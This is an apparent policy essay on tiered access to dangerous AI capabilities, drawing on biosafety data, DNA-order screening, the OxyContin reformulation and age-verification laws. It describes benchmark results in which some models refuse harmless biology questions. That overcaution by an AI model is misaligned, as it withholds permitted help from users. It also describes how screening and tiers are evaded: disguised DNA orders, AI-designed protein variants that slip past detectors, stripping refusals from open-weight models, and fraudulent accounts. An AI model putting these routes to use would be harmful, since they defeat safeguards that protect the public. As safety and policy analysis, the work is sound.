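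The most thorough recent count for which full details are public is *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023). They searched journals, accident databases and news reports, and found that 51 pathogens had infected 309 people in laboratories, eight of whom died. They also found 16 cases of a pathogen escaping containment.

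These totals are certainly too low. The review found three infections in Canada over the whole period, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents there that led to infections in just six years. That paper came out after Blacksell and colleagues had finished searching, so their review could not have included it, but the gap shows how many cases can stay out of the public record. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) extended the review to 2024 and counted 712 infections. Three more years could hardly account for all of the increase, so the total must depend heavily on how researchers search.

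The review sorted cases by the risk group of the organism, because published reports often don't give the biosafety level of the room.

| Risk group of the organism | Infections | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 3 |
| 2 or 3, depending on the country | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 39 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| None assigned | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 309 | 16 |

Infection counts can make group 2 organisms look the most dangerous to work with and group 4 the safest, but they don't account for the far larger number of people who work with group 2 organisms, in hospitals, teaching laboratories and diagnostic services. Suppose that 80 of 100,000 people working with group 2 organisms catch an infection, and one of 1,000 working with group 4 organisms does. Group 2 has 80 times as many infections but a lower risk per person, at 0.8 in 1,000 compared with 1 in 1,000. To compare risks, researchers would need the number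 of people or hours worked at each level, which is missing even for BSL-3 laboratories. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* estimates that there are several thousand BSL-3 laboratories worldwide but notes that there is no official count.

A few large events also distort the totals. Half of the 309 infections came from one bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, and 109 occurred in a single American outbreak among students and staff in teaching and clinical laboratories. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of all infections to procedural errors, such as poor handwashing or the wrong protective equipment, but the share falls to about 41% without *Salmonella* Typhimurium. The category also includes suspected breaches of procedure, so it is partly guesswork.

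Deaths follow a different pattern from infections. The meningitis bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* killed three of the seven people it infected, while *Salmonella* Typhimurium killed one of 154. Both are in risk group 2, where serious disease is supposed to be rare.

Escapes vary even more in their consequences. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and *Brucella* bacteria got out. The review links 10,528 infections to that escape, about 34 times as many as all the laboratory infections it counted. A safety rule could therefore prevent most small accidents and barely change the total number of people infected.

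### Which precautions work?

Researchers can most easily show that a precaution works when they know how people were getting infected. Blacksell and colleagues describe an early investigation of 50 laboratory typhoid infections going back to 1885. The investigators identified the route of infection in 23 cases, and in 16 of those the victim had been sucking liquid into a glass tube by mouth. Forbidding this practice closes off that route, so a controlled trial isn't needed to show that it helps.

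Few modern precautions have such clear support. Kimman, Smit and Klein reviewed the evidence on containment in *Evidence-based biosafety* (2008) and found scarce, fragmented data on how well equipment and whole laboratories perform. Most reported infections had no identified cause, so either nobody noticed a failure or the precautions were not enough. The reviewers could not say how much any one measure adds to safety. Fifteen years later, *The Biosafety Research Road Map* still warned against practices that rest on "folklore". Its open questions include how often laboratories need to recertify the cabinets that protect their staff.

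The precautions may still be useful. Engineers can measure whether a filter traps particles or a room draws air inwards. But nobody knows how many infections each measure prevents in practice, so it's unclear whether a laboratory should spend its next pound on ventilation or on training.

Blacksell and colleagues think laboratory infections have probably become less common since 1951, thanks to better practice, better diagnosis and more awareness of the hazards. A survey that year of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. But the 1951 researchers asked laboratories directly, whereas their review relied on cases that had become public, so some of the apparent fall must come from that difference.

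### A leaking drain at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth, a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a government research institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared a site. Both worked under Britain's strictest containment rules for animal diseases.

The site treated its waste water in two stages. The manufacturer, which grew the virus in very large volumes, added chemicals that killed most of it. The water then ran through old, damaged underground drains to a plant that was supposed to kill the rest. Investigators concluded that water containing live virus had probably leaked from the drains into the ground, and that construction vehicles had then carried contaminated soil off the site.

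The weak point was a pipe between two treatment plants. The sealed rooms, air filters and protective clothing did not fail. A review led by the biologist Brian Spratt found that the institute, the manufacturer and the government had already discussed replacing the pipes but had not found the money.

Blacksell and colleagues attribute most escapes to procedural errors, and engineering failures like Pirbright's are less common. The best-known procedural cases are the SARS infections that came from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic. In Beijing, 747 people were exposed and 11 fell ill. Strict rules did not prevent escapes in any of these places, although nobody can say how many would have happened without them.

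### What laboratories report to the select agent programme

The US select agent programme has better data than most, because laboratories must report every theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen or toxin. A release includes any incident that exposes a worker, such as a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. In its latest annual report, for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program gives these figures:

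| Reports in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Thefts | 0 |
| Losses | 9 |
| Releases in registered laboratories | 83 |
| Releases in unregistered laboratories | 190 |
| Illnesses caused by a release | 0 |

Eight of the nine losses were problems with records, such as a vial that somebody used up without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory later found the missing material.

Unregistered laboratories report so many releases because they often don't know what they are handling. A hospital laboratory may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and only later identify *Brucella* or another listed organism. The rules allow the diagnosis, but the laboratory must then destroy the sample, transfer it or register. In 2024 laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 945 people after releases, and 876 of them worked in unregistered laboratories, which the programme does not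 vet or inspect.

Registered laboratories reported about one release for every 107 of the 8,902 people approved to handle select agents at the end of 2024. The worldwide counts can't provide such a rate. It still doesn't show whether the rules work, because there is no matching figure for laboratories without them. Unregistered laboratories are a poor comparison, since they do different work and nobody counts their staff.

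Laboratories filed 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, or about 91 a year, then 215 in 2023 and 273 in 2024. The share involving an infection fell from 11 of the 639 earlier reports to one of the 488 in 2023 and 2024. Laboratories are therefore more likely to be reporting smaller mishaps and treating exposed staff sooner than to have become much less safe. If a regulator punished every report, laboratories might file fewer of them while becoming more dangerous.

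The programme also states that, since it began in 2003, select agent work in regulated laboratories has killed no workers and made no member of the public ill. This claim does not cover work with strains exempted from the rules. Blacksell and colleagues list two fatal plague infections in American laboratories between 2000 and 2021. One victim, a Chicago scientist who died in 2009, had been working with a weakened strain that the rules exempted as safe. He had an undiagnosed condition that leaves extra iron in the blood, which probably let the bacteria thrive.

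The rules plausibly reduce the harm from accidents, though nobody has measured this effect well. They require training, inspection and prompt treatment, each of which should reduce harm, and regulated laboratories have a good record. But these laboratories might have had a good record anyway, since they tend to be well funded and their staff know they are handling something lethal.

### The cost to research

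The clearest measurements are of the burden the rules place on research. Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues compared the number of scientific papers per million dollars of US funding before and after the US laws of 2001 and 2002 that tightened control of select agents. They did this for anthrax and Ebola, and for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports the results.

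| Organism | Select agent? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 |

After the rules took effect, a paper on anthrax cost almost six times as much as before, and one on Ebola more than twice as much. Papers on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover, also became about 1.5 times as expensive, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the rules. Dividing by that figure leaves a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and a 1.5-fold increase for Ebola.

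Even the adjusted figures may overstate how much the rules reduced papers per dollar. Funding for select agents surged after the anthrax letters of 2001, while funding for *Klebsiella* had no comparable increase. A sudden increase in funding can lower the number of papers per dollar without any new rules, because laboratories have to build rooms, buy equipment and train newcomers before they publish. The researchers also couldn't match individual grants to papers.

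Scientists' accounts support the view that the rules made research slower and more expensive. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reports that researchers told Casman some work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money went on cameras, walls and guards. They had to record exact volumes even when moving small amounts between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, recalled getting clearance for a BSL-4 laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months just to enter a BSL-3 laboratory for training. The Army adds its own requirements, so Hensley's experience was probably worse than most.

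The laws did not drive scientists out of the field overall. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and research did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. However, author turnover was higher than in *Klebsiella* research, and some American anthrax research lost foreign partners. Extra research funding probably masked part of the laws' burden. If a government imposed similar checks on AI users without funding more research, legitimate work might well shrink.

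Higher costs can also make the public less safe. *Pathogen Security* cites Casadevall and Relman's argument that strict rules may hold back research on vaccines and treatments, leaving society more vulnerable to the same pathogens the rules are meant to keep out of the wrong hands. Neither the harm nor the benefit has been quantified, since nobody knows which treatments the rules delayed or which thefts they prevented.

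### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who can't get a pathogen from a registered laboratory might try to order its genetic material from a company that synthesises DNA for research. Many of these companies screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a match, staff check who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. The supplier has to judge a request from a stranger, as an AI provider does when it controls access to a tier.

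American law covers only part of the trade in synthetic DNA and RNA. The select agent rules apply to DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious listed virus, and to sequences that encode the toxic form of a listed toxin. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, they cover only whole genomes, not shorter sequences of concern. Most screening of those shorter sequences has depended on voluntary guidance and individual companies' policies.

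In a 2024 study, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported testing suppliers' screening by sending disguised orders, with the FBI's approval, for pieces of a virus on the select agent list. They ordered on behalf of an organisation that did no laboratory work, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the material. This suggests that screening of both sequences and customers was weak, since the software missed the sequences and few suppliers asked why such a customer wanted them. An attacker would still have faced difficult laboratory work after delivery, and a supplier might have been more suspicious of an unknown individual than of an established organisation.

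The screening tools that suppliers use look for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI programs for designing proteins can propose variants that might do the same job with a quite different sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used openly available design programs to generate thousands of such variants of dangerous proteins, and found that the screening tools did not detect them reliably. The researchers warned the tools' makers, who updated the software before the study appeared. The updated tools detected far more of the variants but still missed about 3% of those most likely to work.

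The study was done entirely on computers, and nobody made the proteins, so it can't show how many would have been harmful. It does show that list-based screening becomes less effective as design tools improve, much as lists of drugs do when chemists invent analogues. It also shows how such a gap can be repaired, since the researchers told the people who could fix the problem before publishing. Checking customers matters more as sequences get harder to check, because it doesn't depend on recognising the design.

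In 2024 the White House published a framework that would have required federally funded researchers, from spring 2025, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. President Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Because the framework worked through conditions on federal funding, it would not have bound private buyers who took no federal money.

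### Attacks too rare to count

The select agent programme's records provide even less evidence about misuse than about accidents. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals for access to select agents and refused 18 people because of the FBI's checks. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one was subject to a mental health restriction. None of these grounds shows that the person planned an attack. The checks may have done more to prevent misuse by discouraging dangerous people from applying, but the programme has no record of people who never applied.

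A check on newcomers would not necessarily have stopped the 2001 anthrax letters, the attack that led to the rules. The FBI concluded that they were sent by a scientist at a US Army laboratory who was authorised to handle the bacteria. The scientist died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was already in the vetted group, and only continued monitoring, like that for Tier 1 agents, might have detected the danger.

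Years without an attack are weak evidence that the rules work. Suppose that, without any rules, someone would use a pathogen from a laboratory in an attack once every 25 years on average. The chance of seeing no attack in the 23 years from 2003 to 2026 would be e^(−23/25), or about 40%. If the rules halved the risk, the chance would rise to about 63%. These chances are too close for 23 years without an attack to show much about whether the rules helped. A clear answer would take several more decades, and by then the pathogens, the technology and the rules would all have changed.

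Attacks are too rare to show whether DNA screening works, but test orders can be sent to every supplier in a single month, and regulators can track the share that ship them from year to year. A high share would be a clear warning, though a low one wouldn't prove that screening prevents attacks. AI developers could test their access tiers in the same way by having trusted outsiders try to get in with false credentials or borrowed accounts, then publishing how many succeeded.

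## What happens when the same thing is available outside the tiers?

Testers with false credentials can measure how often a tier admits the wrong person, but not whether the people it turns away get the same thing elsewhere. Such substitution also weakened the pseudoephedrine rules, and any access tier is vulnerable to it if someone outside the tier offers a close equivalent. Economists have studied one case in unusual detail, a change to a single painkiller.

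### The pill that wouldn't crush

OxyContin releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, so a tablet holds up to 80 mg, compared with at most 10 mg in an ordinary tablet such as Percocet. Crushing the original tablet released the whole dose at once, and people who misused the drug snorted or injected the powder. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma began shipping only a version that turned gummy when crushed. The price stayed the same and patients who swallowed their tablets whole could carry on as before, so the change looked like an ideal control on misuse.

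The new pill reached every state at once, so economists couldn't compare states with and without it. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by how much people had misused OxyContin beforehand, since the change should matter most where misuse was common. Misuse ranged from 0.26% of teenagers and adults in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, according to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020).

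Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, after an abuse-deterrent version replaced the original pill. Until 2010, heroin deaths had followed nearly the same path in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. They then rose fastest where misuse had been highest. Each percentage-point drop in the misuse rate due to the reformulation led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation could explain up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. It did not change total overdose deaths.

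Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached the same conclusion from monthly data. Oxycodone consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a downturn in consumption that quarter, so a general crackdown is an unlikely explanation. Heroin deaths rose most in states that already had an established heroin market and heavy oxycodone use. They found one additional heroin death for each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

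Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the same states for longer and found that the reformulation increased overdose deaths overall. From about 2013, high initial misuse of OxyContin also predicted more deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids. They argue that former OxyContin users gave illegal dealers a larger market, which then grew and changed. If they are right, the reformulation strengthened illegal suppliers, whose products it couldn't control.

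*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that many people moved first to Opana ER, a legal painkiller that was just as easy to crush, rather than to heroin. By January 2012, growth in Opana ER had offset about 41% of the fall in OxyContin. Its maker introduced a crush-resistant version the following month, and more people moved to heroin. If regulators had closed the Opana route in 2010, states with the same OxyContin problem might have had up to 33% less growth in heroin deaths by 2016. That estimate is an upper limit, but it suggests that controlling one product but not its nearest rival can lose much of the benefit.

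Some evidence points the other way. Heroin use had begun to rise before 2010, and Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, cite a study that found the reformulation had no significant effect on the number of people starting heroin. Neither finding explains why deaths began to rise within a month of the switch. Zhao and Sun's own results also link the new pill to more drug arrests and vehicle theft.

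Controls on supply may work better when they also reach the substitute. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) describes research in *Science* that attributes the recent fall in American overdose deaths to a sudden fentanyl shortage, probably linked to tighter Chinese controls on the chemicals used to make the drug. Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (2026) treats changes in supply as one cause among several. If the shortage did reduce deaths, it did so because it affected a drug that most illegal dealers relied on, whereas the OxyContin change affected one brand.

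### Age checks and the sites that ignored them

Laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages are the nearest online equivalent of the Identified tier. Since 2023, 25 American states have passed them. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in nearly all of those states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured the effect on about 550,000 American computers and phones whose owners had agreed to tracking. The tracking software recorded visits even through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location and so gets around a state's block. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites.

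| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The laws therefore removed about a tenth of the total, or a fifth of the time spent on sites that obeyed them. Half of the original time was spent on sites that didn't obey, so enforcement against the sites mattered more than anything users did. The panel contained only adults, whom the laws didn't aim to stop, and the software missed private browsing. The effect on teenagers is uncertain because adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, but computers in homes with children showed a larger drop than those in homes without.

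Search data show a similar pattern. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found that three months after a state's age-verification law, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51%. Searches for its main non-compliant rival had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%.

Britain's age checks, compulsory since July 2025, cover far more of the market. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the checks, found that all ten of the most popular pornography sites now have them. Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a month. Half of those children visited only sites with checks, and 87% of all visits lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children gave up or moved on. Five children visited pornography sites both before and after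 the checks began. Together they went to Pornhub 122 times before and 8 times after, but one of them, a 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub, then tried 25 different sites.

Sites without age checks are still easy to find. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornography terms, a third of first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. Some of those sites gained traffic while sites with checks lost it, and Ofcom has opened 23 investigations covering 88 services, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). The number of daily VPN users in Britain rose from about 650,000 to 1.5 million within weeks, then settled at around 900,000 by November, according to Ofcom figures reported in Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*. Ofcom thinks few children get around the checks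 but admits that they may not report doing so.

The American and British results cover different groups of people, so comparing them isn't a valid test of enforcement. Together they suggest that a check stops casual users more easily than determined ones, and that it becomes less effective as unchecked alternatives become easier to reach.

### Why open weights are the closest equivalent

For AI, the unrestricted site is a model that anyone can download. Nobody can monitor or withdraw a private copy, and removing its refusals is cheap. An attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI rejects doesn't need to forge a certificate if an open-weight model will do the same job. Companies also rent out open-weight models online, so the attacker may not need to own powerful hardware.

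Heroin was at least as strong as OxyContin, and XVideos offered much the same as Pornhub. Open-weight AI models, by contrast, are usually weaker than the best restricted ones, but they catch up. A tier therefore offers strong protection against substitution at first and less each month, until someone publishes a model that matches the restricted one and permanently ends the protection.

Developers of open-weight models can make them poorer substitutes for restricted ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed texts on dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, although it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The models tested were small, and the method works only if every developer near the frontier adopts it. Otherwise, people could switch to an unfiltered model,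 as some OxyContin users switched to Opana ER.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, and the UK's AI Security Institute have both published estimates of the lag.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | Best open and closed models on several tests | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the best of any kind, on a combined index | About 3 months on average |
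| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open and closed models | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The last estimate matters because the strongest open-weight models now come from China. The estimates disagree partly because they use different tests, and a developer can tune a model to do well on popular ones. They also predate Claude Mythos and Astra, so none shows how long open models will take to match the hacking ability that appeared in 2026. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best public models and further behind the models that companies keep to themselves.

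General scores may be a poor guide to dangerous skills. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025, the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to train it to be as dangerous as possible in biology. Even then, it did worse than o3, an earlier restricted model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. Both open and restricted models have improved a great deal since.

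Copying can shorten the lag. Anthropic accused some laboratories of trying to copy Claude by using fraudulent accounts to train on its answers. Stealing a restricted model's weights would end the lag at once.

### Do tiers only inconvenience honest users?

Critics of access tiers can argue that attackers will download an open model, leaving only honest users to go through the checks. The OxyContin evidence partly supports this, because people with a strong need quickly found another supplier. But the argument holds only if an open model is already good enough for the attack. Free software can already clone a voice, and ordinary open-weight models can write convincing fraudulent emails, so strict checks at one company would do little to prevent those uses. Open models are much less likely to match Astra's ability to find unknown flaws and break out of a hardened browser.

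If an open model is as good as the restricted one, honest users who dislike the checks can switch to it too, so the tier burdens them little. If the open model is worse, the tier keeps some capability from attackers. The tier burdens honest users without hindering attackers only if attackers switch more readily than honest users do. This can happen, since a hospital or bank may forbid staff to use an unapproved model, while a criminal has no such rule. No company has published what rejected applicants did next, so how often this happens is unknown.

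A tier can also do harm by driving away legitimate users. A security researcher who tires of refusals and moves to an open-weight model stops generating the records that help a provider spot misuse. If enough customers did the same, companies that host unrestricted models would have more money to improve them, much as OxyContin's former users enlarged the market for heroin.

### What a delay is worth

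Supporters of tiers can accept that open models will catch up and still want the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new hacking capability would lead to ten successful attacks a month if everyone had it, and that a tier prevents six of them each month until an open model arrives six months later. The tier then prevents 36 attacks. If defenders use the six months to repair half of the weaknesses that attackers would have used, they prevent another five attacks a month from then on, and after eight months the repairs have prevented more attacks than the tier did directly. The case for a delay therefore depends heavily on whether defenders use it to make repairs.

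In cybersecurity, defenders have used this extra time unevenly. Glasswing's partners found a great many flaws and could repair their own software before outsiders had the same tools. Open-source projects did much less. Anthropic's public ledger shows about 31 fixes a month, and at that pace it would take almost 15 years to repair the 5,500 vulnerabilities that the company's own scans found. Maintainers may fix the worst flaws first, and the ledger may miss some repairs, but no plausible correction would reduce 15 years to six months. Six more months of restriction would do little for these projects unless somebody also paid for the repairs.

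The delay worked as intended for DNA screening, because the makers of screening tools could act on the warning about AI-designed proteins before the study appeared. They fixed the problem with a software update that a few companies could install. Most biological defences take longer. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, developed faster than any before them, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations in Britain and the United States, and far longer to reach most of the world's people. A lag of half a year is enough time to update a screening tool, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

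The delay also ends if one developer restricts a capability but a rival with an equally strong model sells it to anyone, because attackers then needn't wait for open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both vet users for advanced hacking help, so attackers can't avoid vetting by switching from one to the other. The OxyContin case suggests that the companies gain most by restricting the same capability at about the same time, before users have settled on the supplier with looser vetting.

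## How could a schedule for generative capabilities be built?

Developers can restrict the same capability at the same time only if they agree on how to define it and how much evidence is needed to restrict it. Drug schedules and biosafety rules offer a partial model for that agreement.

### What carries over from drugs and pathogens

Under drug law, a substance's schedule depends on how useful it is as well as how dangerous, and biosafety rules set precautions for a task instead of a whole subject. An AI schedule can copy both. It can also require vetting of people seeking access, as the select agent programme does.

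Unlike drugs, an AI model's answers can be copied. A stock count can reveal that a bottle of pills has been diverted, but nothing goes missing when a user passes on an answer, and a thousand people can use it as easily as one. The nearest AI equivalent of a drug production quota is a limit on how many requests each user can send. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) recommend such limits to guard against bulk theft of sensitive data. But capping quantity achieves less for AI than for drugs, because an attacker may need only one good answer.

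Capabilities within one model can also be harder to separate than drugs. A pharmacist can lock up fentanyl and leave aspirin on the shelf, but removing a model's knowledge of virology may also remove knowledge a doctor needs. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible where wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap heavily.

AI is easier to control than drugs in one respect, because a host can log every use, while nobody can log what a patient does with pills at home. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes comparing those logs with the purpose each user declared. Suppose a researcher who declared work on influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would see that the sequences fit that purpose and let the work continue. If the researcher had instead declared a study of mitochondria, which supply a cell's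 energy, the same sequences would lead to closer questions.

### Categories, checks and responses

Wybitul proposes that experts divide a field into content categories, choose a form of verification for each, and decide how the system responds to users without it. The categories would be much narrower than whole subjects. Working with a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining, growing and purifying it and running specialised equipment, and experts would rate each kind of knowledge by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends. As evidence that such a breakdown can work, Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists some ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Some harmful projects may still require only knowledge that harmless work also needs.

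For moderate risks, Wybitul suggests commercial identity checks, which cost under $2 per user. They are mainly meant to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. They can't establish good intentions, and *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), a proposal for reusable identity checks, notes that holding several passports doesn't make anyone more morally trustworthy. A stricter tier therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as a biosafety certificate.

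If the system classifies an answer as restricted with high confidence, it refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the classification is uncertain, the system can let the model write the answer but keep fuller records and check the text before the user sees it.

Checks do not burden honest users if they apply only to requests that the provider would otherwise refuse, since users can still accept the refusal. But a provider must also add checks to answers that are now freely available, to stop attackers from splitting a harmful project into ordinary-looking questions, and these checks do burden honest users. Wybitul estimated that checks would affect about 0.85% of queries if every question about pathogen biology required verification. By comparison, Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries in an earlier test.

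The 0.85% is a rough figure from a million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "genet" or "neuro". This method counts neuroscience as pathogen biology but misses topics that mention only vaccines or toxins. The data also leave out companies that use Claude through the API, including any drug developers. The average hides how unevenly the burden falls, since a virologist might meet the check in almost every conversation. On the other hand, each user has to verify only once, so a count of queries overstates the inconvenience.

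### Can a system tell the categories apart?

Wybitul did not test whether a system could sort answers into categories, but *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) partly does. Experts wrote 542 biology questions and sorted them into three groups: 249 that models should refuse to answer for the general public, 149 on dual-use research that they should answer only for verified scientists, and 144 that they should answer for anyone. The researchers put the questions to 52 models as unverified users, so the correct behaviour was to refuse the 398 restricted questions and answer the rest.

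Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of restricted questions (96.4%) but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its unnecessary refusals clustered in topics close to the boundary, such as general questions about biosafety or bioweapons. At the other extreme, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the restricted questions.

A model can become stricter without refusing many harmless questions. When the researchers repeated the test in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of restricted questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and it still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Over the same few weeks, GPT-5.5's refusals fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the changes show that a schedule needs regular tests of whether each model still follows it.

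Wybitul also suggests building the categories into the model, with a small module for each restricted subject. When an answer needs a module, the system checks whether the user has clearance. An attacker who avoided activating the module would lose the knowledge stored in it.

The removable parts that Roland and colleagues tested work in a similar way. Switching one off removed the capability about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data, even after the researchers tried to restore it with a small amount of further training. When half the training data had no subject labels, the design worked better than leaving out the labelled material. On the forbidden subjects, the model performed like an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained without the labelled material. The method could therefore tolerate some mistakes in sorting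 the data. Part of the remaining ability was general language skill, which helps with any subject.

### Four axes and the highest rating

Toh and Jain rate whole systems on four axes:

- **Capability:** training compute, benchmark scores and, most importantly, tests of dangerous abilities.
- **Autonomy:** a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed.
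- **Domain consequence:** higher for fields such as biological design and critical infrastructure.
- **Usage and safety:** the purpose for which the developer offers the system, and the evidence that its safeguards work.

Each axis points to Tier 1, 2 or 3, and the highest one decides:

Tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain consequence, usage and safety)

A tutoring program offered for schools would start in Tier 1 but move to Tier 2 if capability tests pointed there, whatever its developer called it. This would keep developers from gaming the schedule by describing their systems more mildly. The autonomy axis also covers a danger that Wybitul's categories miss, because a system that works unsupervised for days can do harm that no user asked for.

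However, the rule leans towards strictness, because a single axis rated too high can raise the final tier. If each of the four axes independently has a one-in-ten chance of rating a system one tier too high, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Adding more axes increases this chance.

The formula also leaves out benefits. A drug schedule that did the same would put fentanyl beside heroin, even though hospitals use fentanyl. Applying the formula to each capability separately would at least stop one dangerous capability from setting the tier for everything else a model does.

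### Highest rating, weighted score or separate ratings

The alternative that drug researchers have used most is a weighted average. The table compares the two methods for two capabilities, using invented scores out of 100 and equal weights.

| | Helping to make a virus spread more easily | Writing fraudulent emails |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible case | 100 | 30 |
| Typical damage | 10 | 50 |
| Number of victims in an ordinary year | 10 | 60 |
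| Ease of misuse | 10 | 60 |
| **Highest score** | 100 | 60 |
| **Weighted average** | 32.5 | 50 |

The average ranks fraudulent emails as the more serious problem, but the order reverses if the worst case gets more than 40% of the total weight and the rest is shared equally. A committee's choice between 35% and 45% would therefore decide which capability gets the stricter tier. Using the highest score avoids this argument over weights, but it can't distinguish a capability that is dangerous in one way from one that is dangerous in every way.

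Weighted scores also share the weakness of the drug-harm rankings, which measured each drug together with the circumstances of its use. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* describes a British scoring of prescription opioids that gave oxycodone 22 points and methadone 30, although oxycodone had helped cause the American opioid crisis. A new AI capability that hardly anyone had used would likewise score low when somebody had to choose its tier.

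A schedule could also keep its ratings separate. Most US government computer systems are rated for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest of the three becomes the overall rating. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for the government's most sensitive systems, instead keeps the three ratings apart in its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), so that each one determines its own controls and officials have less to adjust afterwards.

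For AI, rating each harm separately would let the required proof or controls match the harm. Voice cloning would need the speaker's consent, and an agent working alone would need limits on what it can do without human approval. But four axes with three ratings each give 81 combinations, too many for users to follow. A workable compromise is to set the tier by the most severe harm and use the other ratings to decide which extra proof or controls apply within it.

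### A simple model of the best tier

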